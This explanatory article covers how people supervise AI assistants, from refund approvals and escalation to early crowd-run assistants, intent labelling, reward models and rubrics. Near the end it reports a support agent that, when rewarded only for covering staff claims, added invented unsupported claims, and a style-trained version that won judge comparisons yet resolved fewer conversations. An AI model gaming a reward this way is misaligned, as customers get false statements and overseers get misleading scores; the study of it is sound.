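# Human supervision of AI assistants in use: labelling, feedback and intervention

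## What do people do when they supervise a working AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language or carries out tasks for a user. Some assistants are also agents, which use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands, sending messages or issuing refunds. Human supervision is the work people do to find, stop and repair assistants' mistakes and to make them rarer. Some of this work happens months before a user types anything, and some while the user waits for a reply.

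Annotators do most of the early work: they are paid to label, write or rate the examples that developers use to train or test a model. Supervisors watch the working assistant and can correct it, stop it or take over from it. Users make the requests, and they also supervise whenever they confirm an action, complain or click a rating. One or two companies provide and deploy the assistant. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the terms "provider" and "deployer" from the European Union's AI Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The two are often different firms. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, mentions a company whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model.

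### One refund request

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to ask for a refund because a $180 coffee machine has started to leak six weeks after delivery. The shop's assistant is an agent that runs on a language model the shop rents from an AI company. The shop is imaginary, but every step below has a counterpart in real systems.

Months earlier, annotators read several thousand old messages to the shop and labelled each one by type, such as refund, exchange or delivery question. For refund requests, they also recorded whether the shop owed the money. The shop used some of these labels to train the assistant and kept the rest to test it, so that it could count the assistant's wrong answers before any customer saw them.

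Someone on the staff also maintains the refund policy. The assistant reads it in every conversation, so changing one line can affect every later conversation. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends writing an agent's instructions from the procedures, support scripts and policy documents that a business already has. One example is a retail policy in *τ-Voice* (2026), a test suite for voice agents. The agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer offers a user ID. Before it changes an order, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It must refuse whatever the policy forbids, and it may transfer the customer to a human only if the request lies outside the actions available to it.

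In the coffee machine example, the assistant identifies the customer, finds the order, reads the policy and proposes to refund $153, which is the price less a 15% restocking fee. By saying yes, the customer supervises the assistant but approves an error. The shop charges the fee only on goods that customers return because they don't want them, but the policy is badly worded on this point.

The shop wants staff to approve any refund above $100, so the software holds the payment and shows a supervisor an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse the action. The supervisor notices the fee, refuses the payment and tells the assistant to pay the full $180. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes this approval mechanism for developers, including how a paused run can be stored until the decision arrives and then resume from the same point.

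Then the customer adds that the leak ruined a rug, and asks the shop to pay for that too. The assistant has no tool for damage claims, so it passes the conversation to a staff member, which is called escalation. The staff member reads the exchange, asks for a photograph and settles the claim. This is a takeover, in which a person finishes what the assistant began. Sometimes the user takes over instead, for a single step. Axios reported in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that OpenAI's web agent Operator switched to a "takeover mode" in which the user typed in login and payment details.

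Afterwards the customer clicks a thumbs-down, but nobody at the shop can tell whether it refers to the fee, the rug or the coffee machine. The supervisor leaves a more useful note, that the restocking fee was wrongly applied to a faulty item. A colleague reads the note and rewrites the sentence in the policy. This is a correction, a human change to the assistant's output, instructions or stored knowledge after an error.

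### Changing this case and changing later ones

The supervisor's refusal got one customer the $27 the shop owed but didn't stop the assistant from deducting the same fee again. The rewritten policy should prevent that, though it came too late for this payment. People who supervise assistants are nearly always either correcting a single action or changing how the assistant will act in future, and it is easy to credit one with the benefits of the other.

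Approval, stopping and takeover affect the case the assistant is currently handling. They require a person who is present at the right moment and has the power to act. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that oversight during operation can matter most, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Once the shop has paid the wrong amount, someone has to write to the customer and correct the payment.

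Labels, ratings and corrections change the assistant's later behaviour, through either its model or the text it works from. Nobody has to be available around the clock to provide them, and one good correction can improve thousands of cases. But this only works if somebody has built a mechanism for using people's judgements to change the assistant. Such a mechanism doesn't come with the product, though many users assume it does. Understanding why requires a rough idea of how a language model is made.

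### Why the model does not learn from the conversation

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. When a prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the next one more accurate. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but hasn't been specifically trained in how to treat a customer.

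Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. For the shop, these might be refund conversations in which annotators wrote the reply a good employee would give. Training on them adjusts the model's weights so that similar replies become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's own answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely, usually through a reward model trained to imitate their judgements.

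The developer normally stops adjusting the model's weights at release. The model then computes each reply from those fixed weights and the text it receives: the shop's instructions, the policy and the conversation so far. It can seem to learn within a conversation because the customer's earlier messages are part of that text, but the next customer's conversation starts without them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model in a chat that it did well doesn't change its weights. An assistant that remembers a user is looking up information in a separate database.

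There are decent reasons to freeze a model's weights while it is in use. According to Transformer, if every chat changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably weaken its original training, since neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn new things. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, add that each update to the weights requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks.

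So if a business wants its assistant to improve with use, somebody has to build a way for corrections to change what it does. The simplest is to edit the policy. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the system they describe, built another. Neither method changes the model's weights. In their system, the agent receives feedback when a conversation ends and writes a short rule into an external memory, which it can search in later conversations. If the agent learns only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but not what would have been right. If it also receives the correct sequence of actions, it can store a positive rule. In the refund case, feedback that said only "wrong" would support little more than a warning about the $153, while the supervisor's correction supports "when the item is faulty, refund the full price". The system discards any rule that the agent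 tries to write during a conversation, so that a confident mistake doesn't become permanent.

Developers can change a model's weights by collecting users' conversations and ratings and using them in the next round of training. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to Nguyen's *Human in the Loop in AI Systems*. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says new models are typically released every few months, but it updates its own much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the company trains the model on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions, releasing new versions throughout the day. Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses, which typically arrive within an hour of a suggested edit.

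People disagree about how much is lost where no such route exists. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data. It also presents the opposing view, that a model able to take in months of working history as text may never need new weights to learn a job. Under either view, someone has to record what happened and put it where the model can use it.

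### In the loop and on the loop

People usually describe this supervision as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop", though they use the terms loosely. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's decision before it proceeds, while a system with a human on the loop proceeds by itself as a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

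A good test of whether a supervisor is in the loop or on the loop is whether an action goes ahead while they are away. Under the shop's rule for refunds above $100, the customer waits for the supervisor to return, so the supervisor is in the loop. If the rule were instead to pay after ten minutes unless the supervisor objects, the money would go out, and the supervisor would be on the loop. An older scale of automation levels puts these two arrangements one step apart. Baum and Laux regard the step as a change in kind, because only in the first arrangement is the person's contribution necessary for any result. On their account, a routine sign-off still counts as a gate, even if the supervisor always clicks yes. The same supervisor can hold both positions, approving the large refunds while casually monitoring the small ones on a screen.

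Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, instead classify arrangements by how far the person's answer can alter the result. A supervisor who can only accept or refuse the $153 payment is engaged in "trivial monitoring", which they group with on-the-loop arrangements even though the payment waits for the supervisor's answer. A supervisor has more influence when choosing between several possible refunds at the end, and more still when working the case out with the assistant in repeated exchanges. This distinction is useful for judging a design, since a supervisor who can only accept or refuse could have blocked the wrong refund but not corrected it. But the lunch test seems better for deciding who is in the loop, because it is easier to apply and fits what most people mean by the phrase.

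People also disagree about whether annotators count as humans in the loop. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the term to AI systems that include "human feedback or intervention as part of their operation", and many engineers go further and count labelling and training. Some practitioners reserve the term for people who act on a released system. Sergii Shelpuk, a consultant whom Nguyen interviewed, considers labelling part of building the product and thinks the broad usage dilutes the term. Chiodo and colleagues also exclude human input during training from their definition. The narrow usage has the practical advantage of showing that someone can act on the system while it is in use. Under the broad usage, a shop that advertises "a human in the loop" might mean that a person approves each large refund or that somebody labelled old messages last spring, and only the person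 approving refunds can stop a wrong payment.

The term "on the loop" doesn't clearly separate live supervision from later supervision, either. Baum and Laux apply it to the supervisor at the live screen, a manager who reviews last week's logs and adjusts the system, and a person who sets limits in advance and revises them with experience. The colleague who rewrote the refund policy fits the last description.

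### Missed errors and false alarms

Any check on an assistant can fail by letting a wrong case through (a missed error) or by stopping a case that was fine (a false alarm). Suppose the shop replaces its $100 rule with a monitoring program that flags suspicious refunds for a supervisor. Over a month the assistant proposes 1,000 refunds, and an auditor later reviews them all.

| | Refund was wrong | Refund was right | Total |
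|---|---|---|---|
| Program sent it to a supervisor | 40 | 60 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Program let it through | 10 (missed errors) | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that were wrong: 40 / (40 + 60) = 40%. Recall is the share of wrong cases that the program flagged: 40 / (40 + 10) = 80%. The supervisor notices low precision because most cases in the queue need no attention. When recall is low, many wrong cases go unflagged and affect customers and the shop's accounts, and the supervisor may never hear of them.

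Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. The program sorted 930 of the 1,000 refunds (93%) correctly. Only 50 refunds were wrong, so a program that never flagged anything would score 95% without catching any of them.

Raising either precision or recall usually lowers the other. If the shop lowers the program's threshold for flagging a refund, it might flag 300 refunds and catch 48 of the 50 errors. Recall rises to 96%, precision falls to 16%, and the supervisor has three times as much to read. Whether that is worth it depends on what a wrong refund costs compared with a few minutes of someone's time.

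Precision also depends on how often the assistant errs. Suppose the assistant improves so that only 10 refunds in 1,000 are wrong, while the program still catches 80% of errors and flags about 6% of good refunds. The program now catches 8 errors and raises about 63 false alarms, so its precision drops to roughly 11%, even though the program is no worse than before.

The same table can measure a human supervisor if its two rows are relabelled "supervisor refused" and "supervisor approved". In both versions, the 10 missed errors are the hardest number to get, because they are among cases that nobody had reason to open. The shop can calculate precision from the flagged refunds alone, but for recall somebody also has to check the other 900, or at least a random sample of them. One error in a sample of 90 would suggest about ten among the 900, though with a sample that small the true figure could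 easily be several times higher or lower.

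## How did the first assistants with staff behind them divide the work?

The refund assistant in the imaginary shop handles most messages by itself and passes unusual ones to staff. A decade ago, an assistant that could chat about anything worked nearly the other way round. People wrote the replies, and software took over whatever small parts it could. The builders hoped the software's share would grow until the assistant needed hardly anyone. Several teams tried this between 2013 and 2018, and their figures show fairly clearly what work people ended up doing.

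The first assistants used staff because people could answer requests that nobody had foreseen, which the software of the time mostly could not. Lebrun, Bottou and Baroni (2017), of Facebook's AI research group, explained in *The long game towards understanding dialog* that even when a system used machine learning to interpret a message, if/then rules generally determined its answer.

### Chorus

*Chorus* (Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues, 2013) described a chat assistant run by several crowd workers, people who take small paid jobs through online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. To the user, it looked like a single assistant. Each worker saw the conversation and could propose a reply or vote for someone else's, and the user saw a reply once a majority of the connected workers backed it. Because workers came and went, a separate group kept a list of facts about the user for newcomers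 to read.

The system organised its workers largely through pay. A worker earned 3 cents for proposing a reply that the others accepted, 1 cent for voting for such a reply, and a fiftieth of a cent for taking any action. Workers therefore had a reason to vote for a colleague's good answer instead of adding a mediocre one. They could make at most three contributions per user message.

In the main test, 12 users followed loose scripts, asking, for example, what to do in Houston that wasn't too touristy. The researchers judged that the crowd fully answered 92.85% of the questions. They counted a question as fully answered if the user got something to act on, which is a weaker standard than checking every fact. *Real-Time Conversational Crowd Assistants* (Lasecki, 2013) gives a lower figure of 84.62%, from an earlier pilot where conversations cost about $0.83 on average.

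Using a group made the service much more reliable. A lone worker failed to complete a third of the conversations, while groups met the user's goal in all 24 of theirs. The average wait for a reply fell from 103 seconds with one worker to 50 seconds with a voting group. But the user, or whoever paid for the service, had to pay several people for each conversation.

Chorus opened to the public in May 2016, and 59 people held 320 conversations with it in the first month. In *Is there anything else I can help you with?*, Huang, Lasecki and colleagues (2017) calculated that keeping ten workers on standby around the clock would cost about $3,500 a month, even at 20 cents per half hour each. They instead recruited workers separately for each conversation. The first reply took 72 seconds on average, and a conversation of about 11 minutes cost around $5. Later changes cut the cost to $2.29 but raised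 the wait to 110 seconds.

Voting didn't help much when there was no single right answer. When users asked where the assistant was, one was told "the United Kingdom" and another "Florida". Workers also kept asking users whether they needed anything else, partly because nobody could tell when a conversation had ended. Still, people kept using the assistant. *On Automating Conversations* (Huang, 2020) counts more than 420 users and 2,200 conversations over two years.

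### Evorus: automating the crowd piece by piece

By 2017 the team had stored thousands of messages and recorded which replies workers had voted for. In *Evorus*, Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018) used that record to try to replace the crowd gradually. Workers stayed in every conversation while software took on parts of their job.

The team began by letting chatbots propose replies alongside the workers. The full version of Evorus scored every chatbot for each user message by multiplying the rate at which workers had accepted its replies by how closely the new message resembled those it had answered successfully. Evorus then called the top scorer and a randomly chosen lower-ranked chatbot, because a new chatbot might otherwise never be tried. New chatbots started with an assumed acceptance rate of 30%.

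One of the chatbots reused workers' old answers. It represented each message as a list of numbers based on the meanings of its words, found the two stored messages closest to the new one, and proposed a reply that workers had given to one of them. It started with 3,814 user messages from Chorus, and the collection could grow without anyone retraining a model.

As a last step, the team trained a program to approve replies, using 2,356 that workers had voted up or down. It recognised good replies well but caught only 13% of the bad ones, so the team let it upvote replies but not downvote them. A correct vote saved 600 points of worker pay, while a wrong one cost about 889 points on average, because a bad reply that got through still earned its supporters a bonus. Using these figures, the team chose a confidence threshold for voting at which the program had an estimated precision of 82% and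 recall of 75% in picking out good replies.

Evorus sent a reply to the user when it met this condition:

upvotes − 0.5 × downvotes ≥ 0.4 × number of active workers

Proposing a reply counted as upvoting it. With five workers, the maximum, the right-hand side is 2, so a proposal needed one supporter besides its author, or two if somebody voted against it. With one or two workers it is below 1, so the author's own vote was enough and no other worker had to approve the reply. A chatbot's reply needed at least one human vote at first, and later at least two.

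The deployment lasted just over five months, with 80 participants and 281 conversations. The team switched off the automation for 129 of those conversations for comparison. The table shows them alongside the 113 from the first automated phase.

| Average | Crowd alone | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' replies per conversation | 12.98 | 13.58 |
| Chatbots' replies per conversation | 0 | 1.93 |
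| Human upvotes per reply | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Cost per reply | $0.211 | $0.142 |

Chatbots supplied 12.44% of the replies, human voting fell by 13.81%, and the cost per reply fell by about a third. But the workers wrote slightly more replies per conversation than before. Users also wrote a little more in the automated phase, which explains some of the increase, but many of the chatbots' replies seem to have added to the workers' replies rather than replaced them. The averages imply that a whole conversation cost roughly $2.20 instead of $2.74, a saving of about a fifth.

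In this phase, the software did best at the parts of a conversation that required the least understanding. The most successful chatbot picked at random from 13 stock phrases, such as a request for more details, regardless of what had been said. Workers accepted 42% of its suggestions, compared with 31–33% for the other three chatbots and 72% for human proposals.

Crowd workers rated the quality of 54 conversations with automatic replies and 46 without on five-point scales. Satisfaction and comfort were 0.1 higher with automation, but clarity fell from 4.04 to 3.74 and responsiveness from 3.88 to 3.52. The team concluded that automation hadn't made conversations worse, which seems a bit generous given the drops in clarity and responsiveness. Only 13 users answered the survey asking for their own ratings, too few to settle the question.

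### Calendar.help: most of the time went on the hard cases

Scheduling a meeting is a much narrower job than open conversation, and Microsoft's researchers made more progress on it. A user of Calendar.help copied an assistant called Cal into an email, and Cal wrote to the other people to find a time. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system broke each request into small tasks, such as finding the meeting's length or location. Software did a task if it could. If it was unsure, or if nobody had automated that task, a worker saw the email and a single question about it. A worker who couldn't answer clicked a button to send the whole request to a trained assistant, who read the history and decided what to do next.

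The largest trial ran from April to August 2016, when 178 employees of a large technology company made 1,894 requests, of which 1,626 ended in a scheduled meeting. Software and small tasks done by people were enough for 39% of the requests, which took 2.6 minutes of human work on average. The other 61% needed a trained assistant at some point and took an average of 19.3 minutes. By these averages, the harder requests took about 92% of the working time, so fully automating the easier ones would have saved only about 8% of the labour.

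(These figures don't show that small tasks are seven times as efficient. As Cranshaw and colleagues acknowledge, the requests that reached a trained assistant were probably harder to begin with.)

Trained assistants had handled everything in the first trial, in April 2015, so going from 0% to 39% in about a year was real progress. The team achieved most of it by finding recurring requests and writing fixed procedures for them. Little of it came from software replacing people, since the versions in use had limited automation. For example, some users wanted the invitee's phone number on the invitation. At first a trained assistant had to ask for it, but later a standard procedure let a worker handle that step without knowing the rest of the case.

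When the team tested simple rules on past requests, the rules found the right meeting length 62% of the time and the right meeting time only 39% of the time. The team decided to offer the extracted times to workers as suggestions instead of fully automating the task. This would speed up the work, and workers would produce training examples by confirming or rejecting the suggestions.

### Facebook M

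Facebook's assistant, M, took on a much broader job. *Meet M, Facebook’s personal assistant that lives inside Messenger* (Kokalitcheva, 2015) reported its launch that August. M booked flights and restaurants, argued with users' cable companies, and once sent parrots to a newsroom. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, the software drafted a reply and a contractor passed it on or wrote a better one. The system learned from both the approved drafts, which served as examples of good answers, and the contractors' corrections. Big Medium's *Facebook’s Perfect, Impossible Chatbot* describes how a person invisibly took over when the software couldn't interpret a request at all.

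The plan depended on these examples eventually making most of the contractors unnecessary. In November 2015 David Marcus, who ran Messenger, told BuzzFeed News that M had a good chance of scaling up. But M reached only about 2,000 people, all in California, according to Quartz's *Facebook is shuttering M, its personal assistant*, though contractors staffed it day and night for more than two years. It closed on 19 January 2018.

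CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) quotes Facebook's closing statement, which said the company had launched M to learn what people needed and expected from an assistant. The statement didn't cover how far the automation had got. Facebook's researchers had been more open about the general problem nine months earlier, when Lebrun and colleagues wrote that natural conversation with a chatbot would need a number of research breakthroughs. M survived only as a feature that made simple suggestions in Messenger, such as sharing your location when a friend asks where you are.

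### Why the automation stalled

These systems learned from their own conversations, but many requests were too rare to learn from. Chorus users asked about luggage rules, wedding gowns and food after dental surgery, and one used it to practise Spanish. A few thousand old conversations contain perhaps one example of each. Evorus also chose chatbots by topic. Huang points out that this works poorly for a skill like negotiation, which comes up in house sales, salaries and shopping, and for social conversation, which has no single clear topic. Open-ended questions, such as which school to attend, were also hard because the workers' shared list of facts was too simple to organise the arguments and workers didn't easily agree on an answer.

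The costs were also concentrated in the long cases, which still needed staff after software had first taken over the short, predictable steps. The Calendar.help figures are the clearest example. Staff had to be trained and on shift for the hard requests even when software handled the easy ones.

Having people behind the assistant probably made this worse, because users noticed that it could do more than other software and asked for more. Chorus users asked it to book flights and make phone calls. One Calendar.help user wanted Cal to look up a point of federal law before a meeting, and others asked for weekly summaries. This explanation is tentative, because the evidence is anecdotal and Huang and colleagues suspected that many people who requested bookings were just exploring, since they rarely supplied the details a worker would need.

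The same record can also be read more favourably. The staff kept the service usable from the first day while the software was still poor, and weak software could contribute because a person would usually catch its mistakes. Huang defends the approach on these grounds. I find this a convincing case for building assistants this way, but it doesn't imply that the need for staff will shrink on any particular schedule.

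### What large language models changed

Large language models removed much of the first obstacle. Developers no longer had to collect examples of each kind of request from their own services, because pre-training on a huge body of text gave the models a broad ability to converse. One early example was Blender, described in Fortune's *Facebook creates the most human chatbot yet* (2020). Facebook pre-trained it on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit, then fine-tuned it on a more carefully chosen set of conversations to reduce the risk of offensive replies. Evorus, by comparison, had started with 3,814 user messages and could only repeat old replies, whereas a language model composes new ones.

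Much of the human work then moved to the period before release, when annotators write and rate the examples that shape the model's behaviour. After release, the model now answers first and a person handles the exceptions, which reverses the earlier default. A current assistant can answer most of the questions people put to Chorus without crowd workers, and it can read an email reply about meeting times far better than Calendar.help's rules could.

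However, some of the work that reached Calendar.help's trained assistants had little to do with language. Of the recorded reasons for escalation, 27% were that none of the proposed times suited everyone, 26% that somebody hadn't replied, and 7% that the system couldn't open the organiser's calendar. A better model can send a politer reminder or propose more times, but sometimes a person has to decide whose appointment should move.

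### Human work presented as automation

All of these systems made it hard for a user to tell whether a person or software was replying. When users asked, M's standard answer was that it was AI and that humans trained it. Facebook had announced that people supervised M, but a user couldn't know whether a person had written a particular message.

This matters for workers as well as users. One Chorus user sent hate speech, sexual content and descriptions of criminal threats over nearly three conversations, apparently believing that Chorus was a machine. After realising that people were reading, the user apologised and behaved normally from then on. In another conversation, a worker falsely told a user that Chorus needed to verify their real name. Lasecki and colleagues had already argued in 2013 that developers must tell users when people are involved, so that users can decide what to reveal.

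Many Calendar.help invitees, by contrast, took Cal for a human assistant. Cranshaw and colleagues concluded that such a system should make clear that several people may handle a request. Their workers signed non-disclosure agreements, and each small task showed only the information needed to complete it.

Hidden labour can also mislead investors, who need to know how much of the work software does. If an employee has to complete every order, costs rise with every new customer. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million for the app, which supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any online shop. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines entered the orders by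 hand. A company can lawfully pay people to complete its customers' purchases, so the alleged crime is that Saniger misled investors about the automation.

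## How do annotators' labels and ratings teach an assistant?

In the months before an assistant is released, annotators sort messages, organize reference material, write answers, compare the model's answers and write the criteria for grading them. Some of this work changes the model's weights. The rest changes only what text the model reads or which program handles a request, and mistakes in this work are much easier to fix.

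### Sorting requests by intent

An intent is what the user wants done, such as cancelling an order. The annotator sees one message, perhaps with the lines before it, and picks an intent from a list. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced *BANKING77*, a widely used collection of 13,083 banking queries sorted under 77 intents. For example, "My physical card is not working" goes under "card not working". A model trained on such pairs learns to give the same label to new wordings of the same request.

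The label a message receives often determines what the assistant does next. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a bank assistant in which a classifier labels each message and passes it to a specialised agent. It labels "pay people I owe" as a payment, so the message goes to the agent that makes transfers. If it labelled the message as a general question, the customer would presumably get an explanation of transfers instead of a transfer.

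A category that is too broad can also expose every customer in it to the same mistake. Suppose the imaginary shop has a single intent called "refund", and the assistant looks up the same policy page for every refund request. A badly worded line about the restocking fee then affects both the customer whose coffee machine leaks and the customer who no longer wants theirs. If the shop splits the intent into "faulty item" and "changed mind", each can have its own page, and the page for faulty items needn't mention the fee.

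Merging categories is easier than splitting them. *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) reduced 30 categories to 20, partly by combining code generation, debugging and system administration. A program can make that change to old labels in seconds. But to split "refund" by whether the item was faulty, a person or another model has to reread every old refund message, because the label doesn't record that detail.

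That favours starting with narrow categories, but narrow ones overlap more, and some will have so few examples that a classifier learns very little from them. In a set of banking dialogues that *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) analysed, 243 messages were requests for an account balance and only three were about a credit score.

Designers usually take categories from what people ask and what the business needs to distinguish. For Microsoft's workplace assistant, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) combined a list from product managers with categories that a language model had found in public ChatGPT conversations. A small language model then sorted the users' prompts, a job annotators would once have done.

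The list has to change as new kinds of request arrive. Zendesk, which makes customer-support software, updates its topic lists weekly. Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski (2026) describe the procedure in *RAILS*. For each new support ticket, a search finds the existing topics closest in meaning (five in the published tests). A language model reads the ticket and reuses one of those topics, creates a new one, or marks the ticket as having no content. If a new topic is nearly identical in meaning to an old one, the program merges them. The next week's run starts from the resulting list, so recurring topics keep their names.

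On about 110,000 tickets from each of four companies, this method sorted 93–96% of tickets into topics, while Zendesk's previous method left about 30% unsorted on average. Its groupings matched a reference set loosely, scoring 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match (the previous method scored 0.05). Another language model produced the reference set, so the score doesn't measure how often a person would agree. Zendesk uses the topics to find gaps in help centres, write articles and supply its AI tools with information, so sorting mistakes can affect all of these. People control the process mostly through a written prompt that defines a topic and how specific it should be.

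Current models can often answer a customer without anyone first labelling the intent of the request. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) proposes comparing a model that answers directly with one that classifies the request before answering. Whichever gives better answers, a business will probably keep some intent labels, since it also needs them to route requests and to count which kinds go badly.

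### Arranging what the assistant reads

Staff who maintain a knowledge base, the collection of articles an assistant can search, also label each article with a title, a short description, and tags for the product or customers it covers. This labelling doesn't change the model's weights, but the tags affect which articles the assistant finds. If a shop files its warranty rules only under model numbers, a search for "leaking" may miss them. Once someone fixes the tags, the assistant will find the rules the same day.

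An article missing from the knowledge base is a bigger problem. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps while building a support agent for a referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. They had an AI agent break 2,760 replies written by human staff into 8,680 factual claims, then search the knowledge base and recorded customer data for support for each one. The agent found full support for 74.8% of the claims.

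About half of the remaining claims depended on customer records that were missing or incomplete. Others involved undocumented rules. Editors and developers used the list to add articles, clarify rules and give the agent access to more data.

The team then tested whether better searching would help by replacing the agent's search results with exactly the right passages in 207 conversations that depended on the knowledge base. The share of its answers with an unsupported or rule-breaking statement fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%. But this knowledge base had only 12 files, each with a short description that the agent could always see. How the articles are arranged probably matters much more in a company with thousands of overlapping ones.

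Software has also started to do the filing. In the system that *Reimagining Enterprise RAG for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes, the agents that produce documents also classify them, without manual cataloguing. In *Help Without Being Asked* (2026), a language model compares each answer with the rest of the conversation, then keeps, deletes or rewrites the entries the answer drew on.

### Writing model answers

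An annotator can write the reply that a good assistant would give to a request. The model learns tone, length and the usual order of steps from fine-tuning on such replies. It can also learn to assert whatever the annotator asserted.

That last habit causes trouble when the writer knew something the model can't look up. Suppose a staff member checks a payment record and writes "your bonus will arrive on Friday". The reply is accurate, but a model trained on it without access to the record may learn to promise dates. In the referral programme, only 54.8% of staff replies had every claim and question accounted for, so nearly half carried some of this risk.

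Stoianov and colleagues removed the unsupported claims from the staff replies and trained a model on the cleaned text. The resulting agent addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of cases. When the training data was instead filtered examples from GPT-5.5, a stronger model that had worked through the requests with the same tools the agent uses, the figure was 80.4%. Part of the gap may arise because GPT-5.5's examples included the searches and drafts that led to the answer, while the staff replies contained only the final text.

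### Comparing two answers

It takes much less time to choose between two answers than to write a good one. The annotator sees a request with two replies from the model and picks the better. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores of answers A and B to the chance that an annotator prefers A:

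P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the two scores, and e is about 2.718. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a 2-point gap gives 88% and a 3-point gap gives 95%. The result depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

The reward model's first scores are close to arbitrary. For each pair, the training program calculates the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice, then adjusts the reward model's weights to raise it. Less probable choices cause larger adjustments. If the chosen answer scored 1 point below the other, its probability was 27%, and the push to raise its relative score is proportional to the remaining 73%. If it scored 1 point above, its probability was 73%, and the push is proportional to 27%.

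The reward model then scores answers in place of the annotators. The assistant produces several answers to a request, say four that score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 1. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training program makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely, and repeats this over thousands of requests. Developers often add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers fairly similar to the ones annotators compared.

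The assistant learns whatever made annotators choose one answer over another, which may be politeness or length. An annotator who can't see the order can't tell that $153 is the wrong refund, and may well prefer the friendlier message. Ratings by ordinary users can be used for the same kind of training, but they have further problems.

In the referral programme, the answers that won more comparisons did not work better. One version of the agent had earned extra reward for answering in the style of staff templates. An AI judge, calibrated against human annotations and guided by those templates, preferred this version's answers to the final version's in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But in a live trial with about 3,800 customers for each version, the template-trained version closed 78.6% of conversations without staff, compared with 84.4% for the final version.

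### Scoring answers with rubrics

Rubrics record what makes an answer good, while comparisons record only which answer is better. To write a rubric, an annotator, often an expert in the subject, reads a request and lists what a good answer must contain or avoid, usually with a weight for each item. Another person or a language model then checks an answer against the list.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains why AI companies started buying rubrics in bulk. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had learned to sound clever but were still too unreliable for much practical work. Programming was the exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. No comparable check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for work in their fields.

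*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical way to turn a rubric into a reward. An answer earns a criterion's weight if it does something desirable, or if it avoids something undesirable, and the program divides the sum by the total of all the weights. A rubric for the coffee machine might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply offering $153 | Reply offering $180 |
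|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the full price | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Says when the money will arrive | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the inconvenience | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Charges a restocking fee (undesirable) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reward | 12 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

The training program uses these rewards just as it would use a reward model's scores. An annotator comparing the two replies on overall impression might have preferred the first, which is more complete. The rubric gives the refund more weight, but it also counts the same mistake twice. The assistant gets no credit for anything the rubric's author forgot to include, so training can produce answers that satisfy the rubric but still disappoint the customer.

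Stoianov and colleagues found that small changes in what a reward counts can have large effects. When they rewarded the agent only for covering the supported claims in staff replies, an AI judge flagged 76.7% of its text answers for unsupported or rule-breaking statements, because adding invented claims cost nothing. Rewarding only factual support cut that to 24.8%, but the agent addressed the customer's need less often. The core of their final reward was:

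p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

In this formula, p is the share of the answer's claims that the agent's evidence supports, and c is roughly the share of the verified staff claims that the answer covers. A fully supported answer that covers half of the staff claims earns 0.65. An answer that covers all of the staff claims earns 0.5 if half of its own claims are unsupported.

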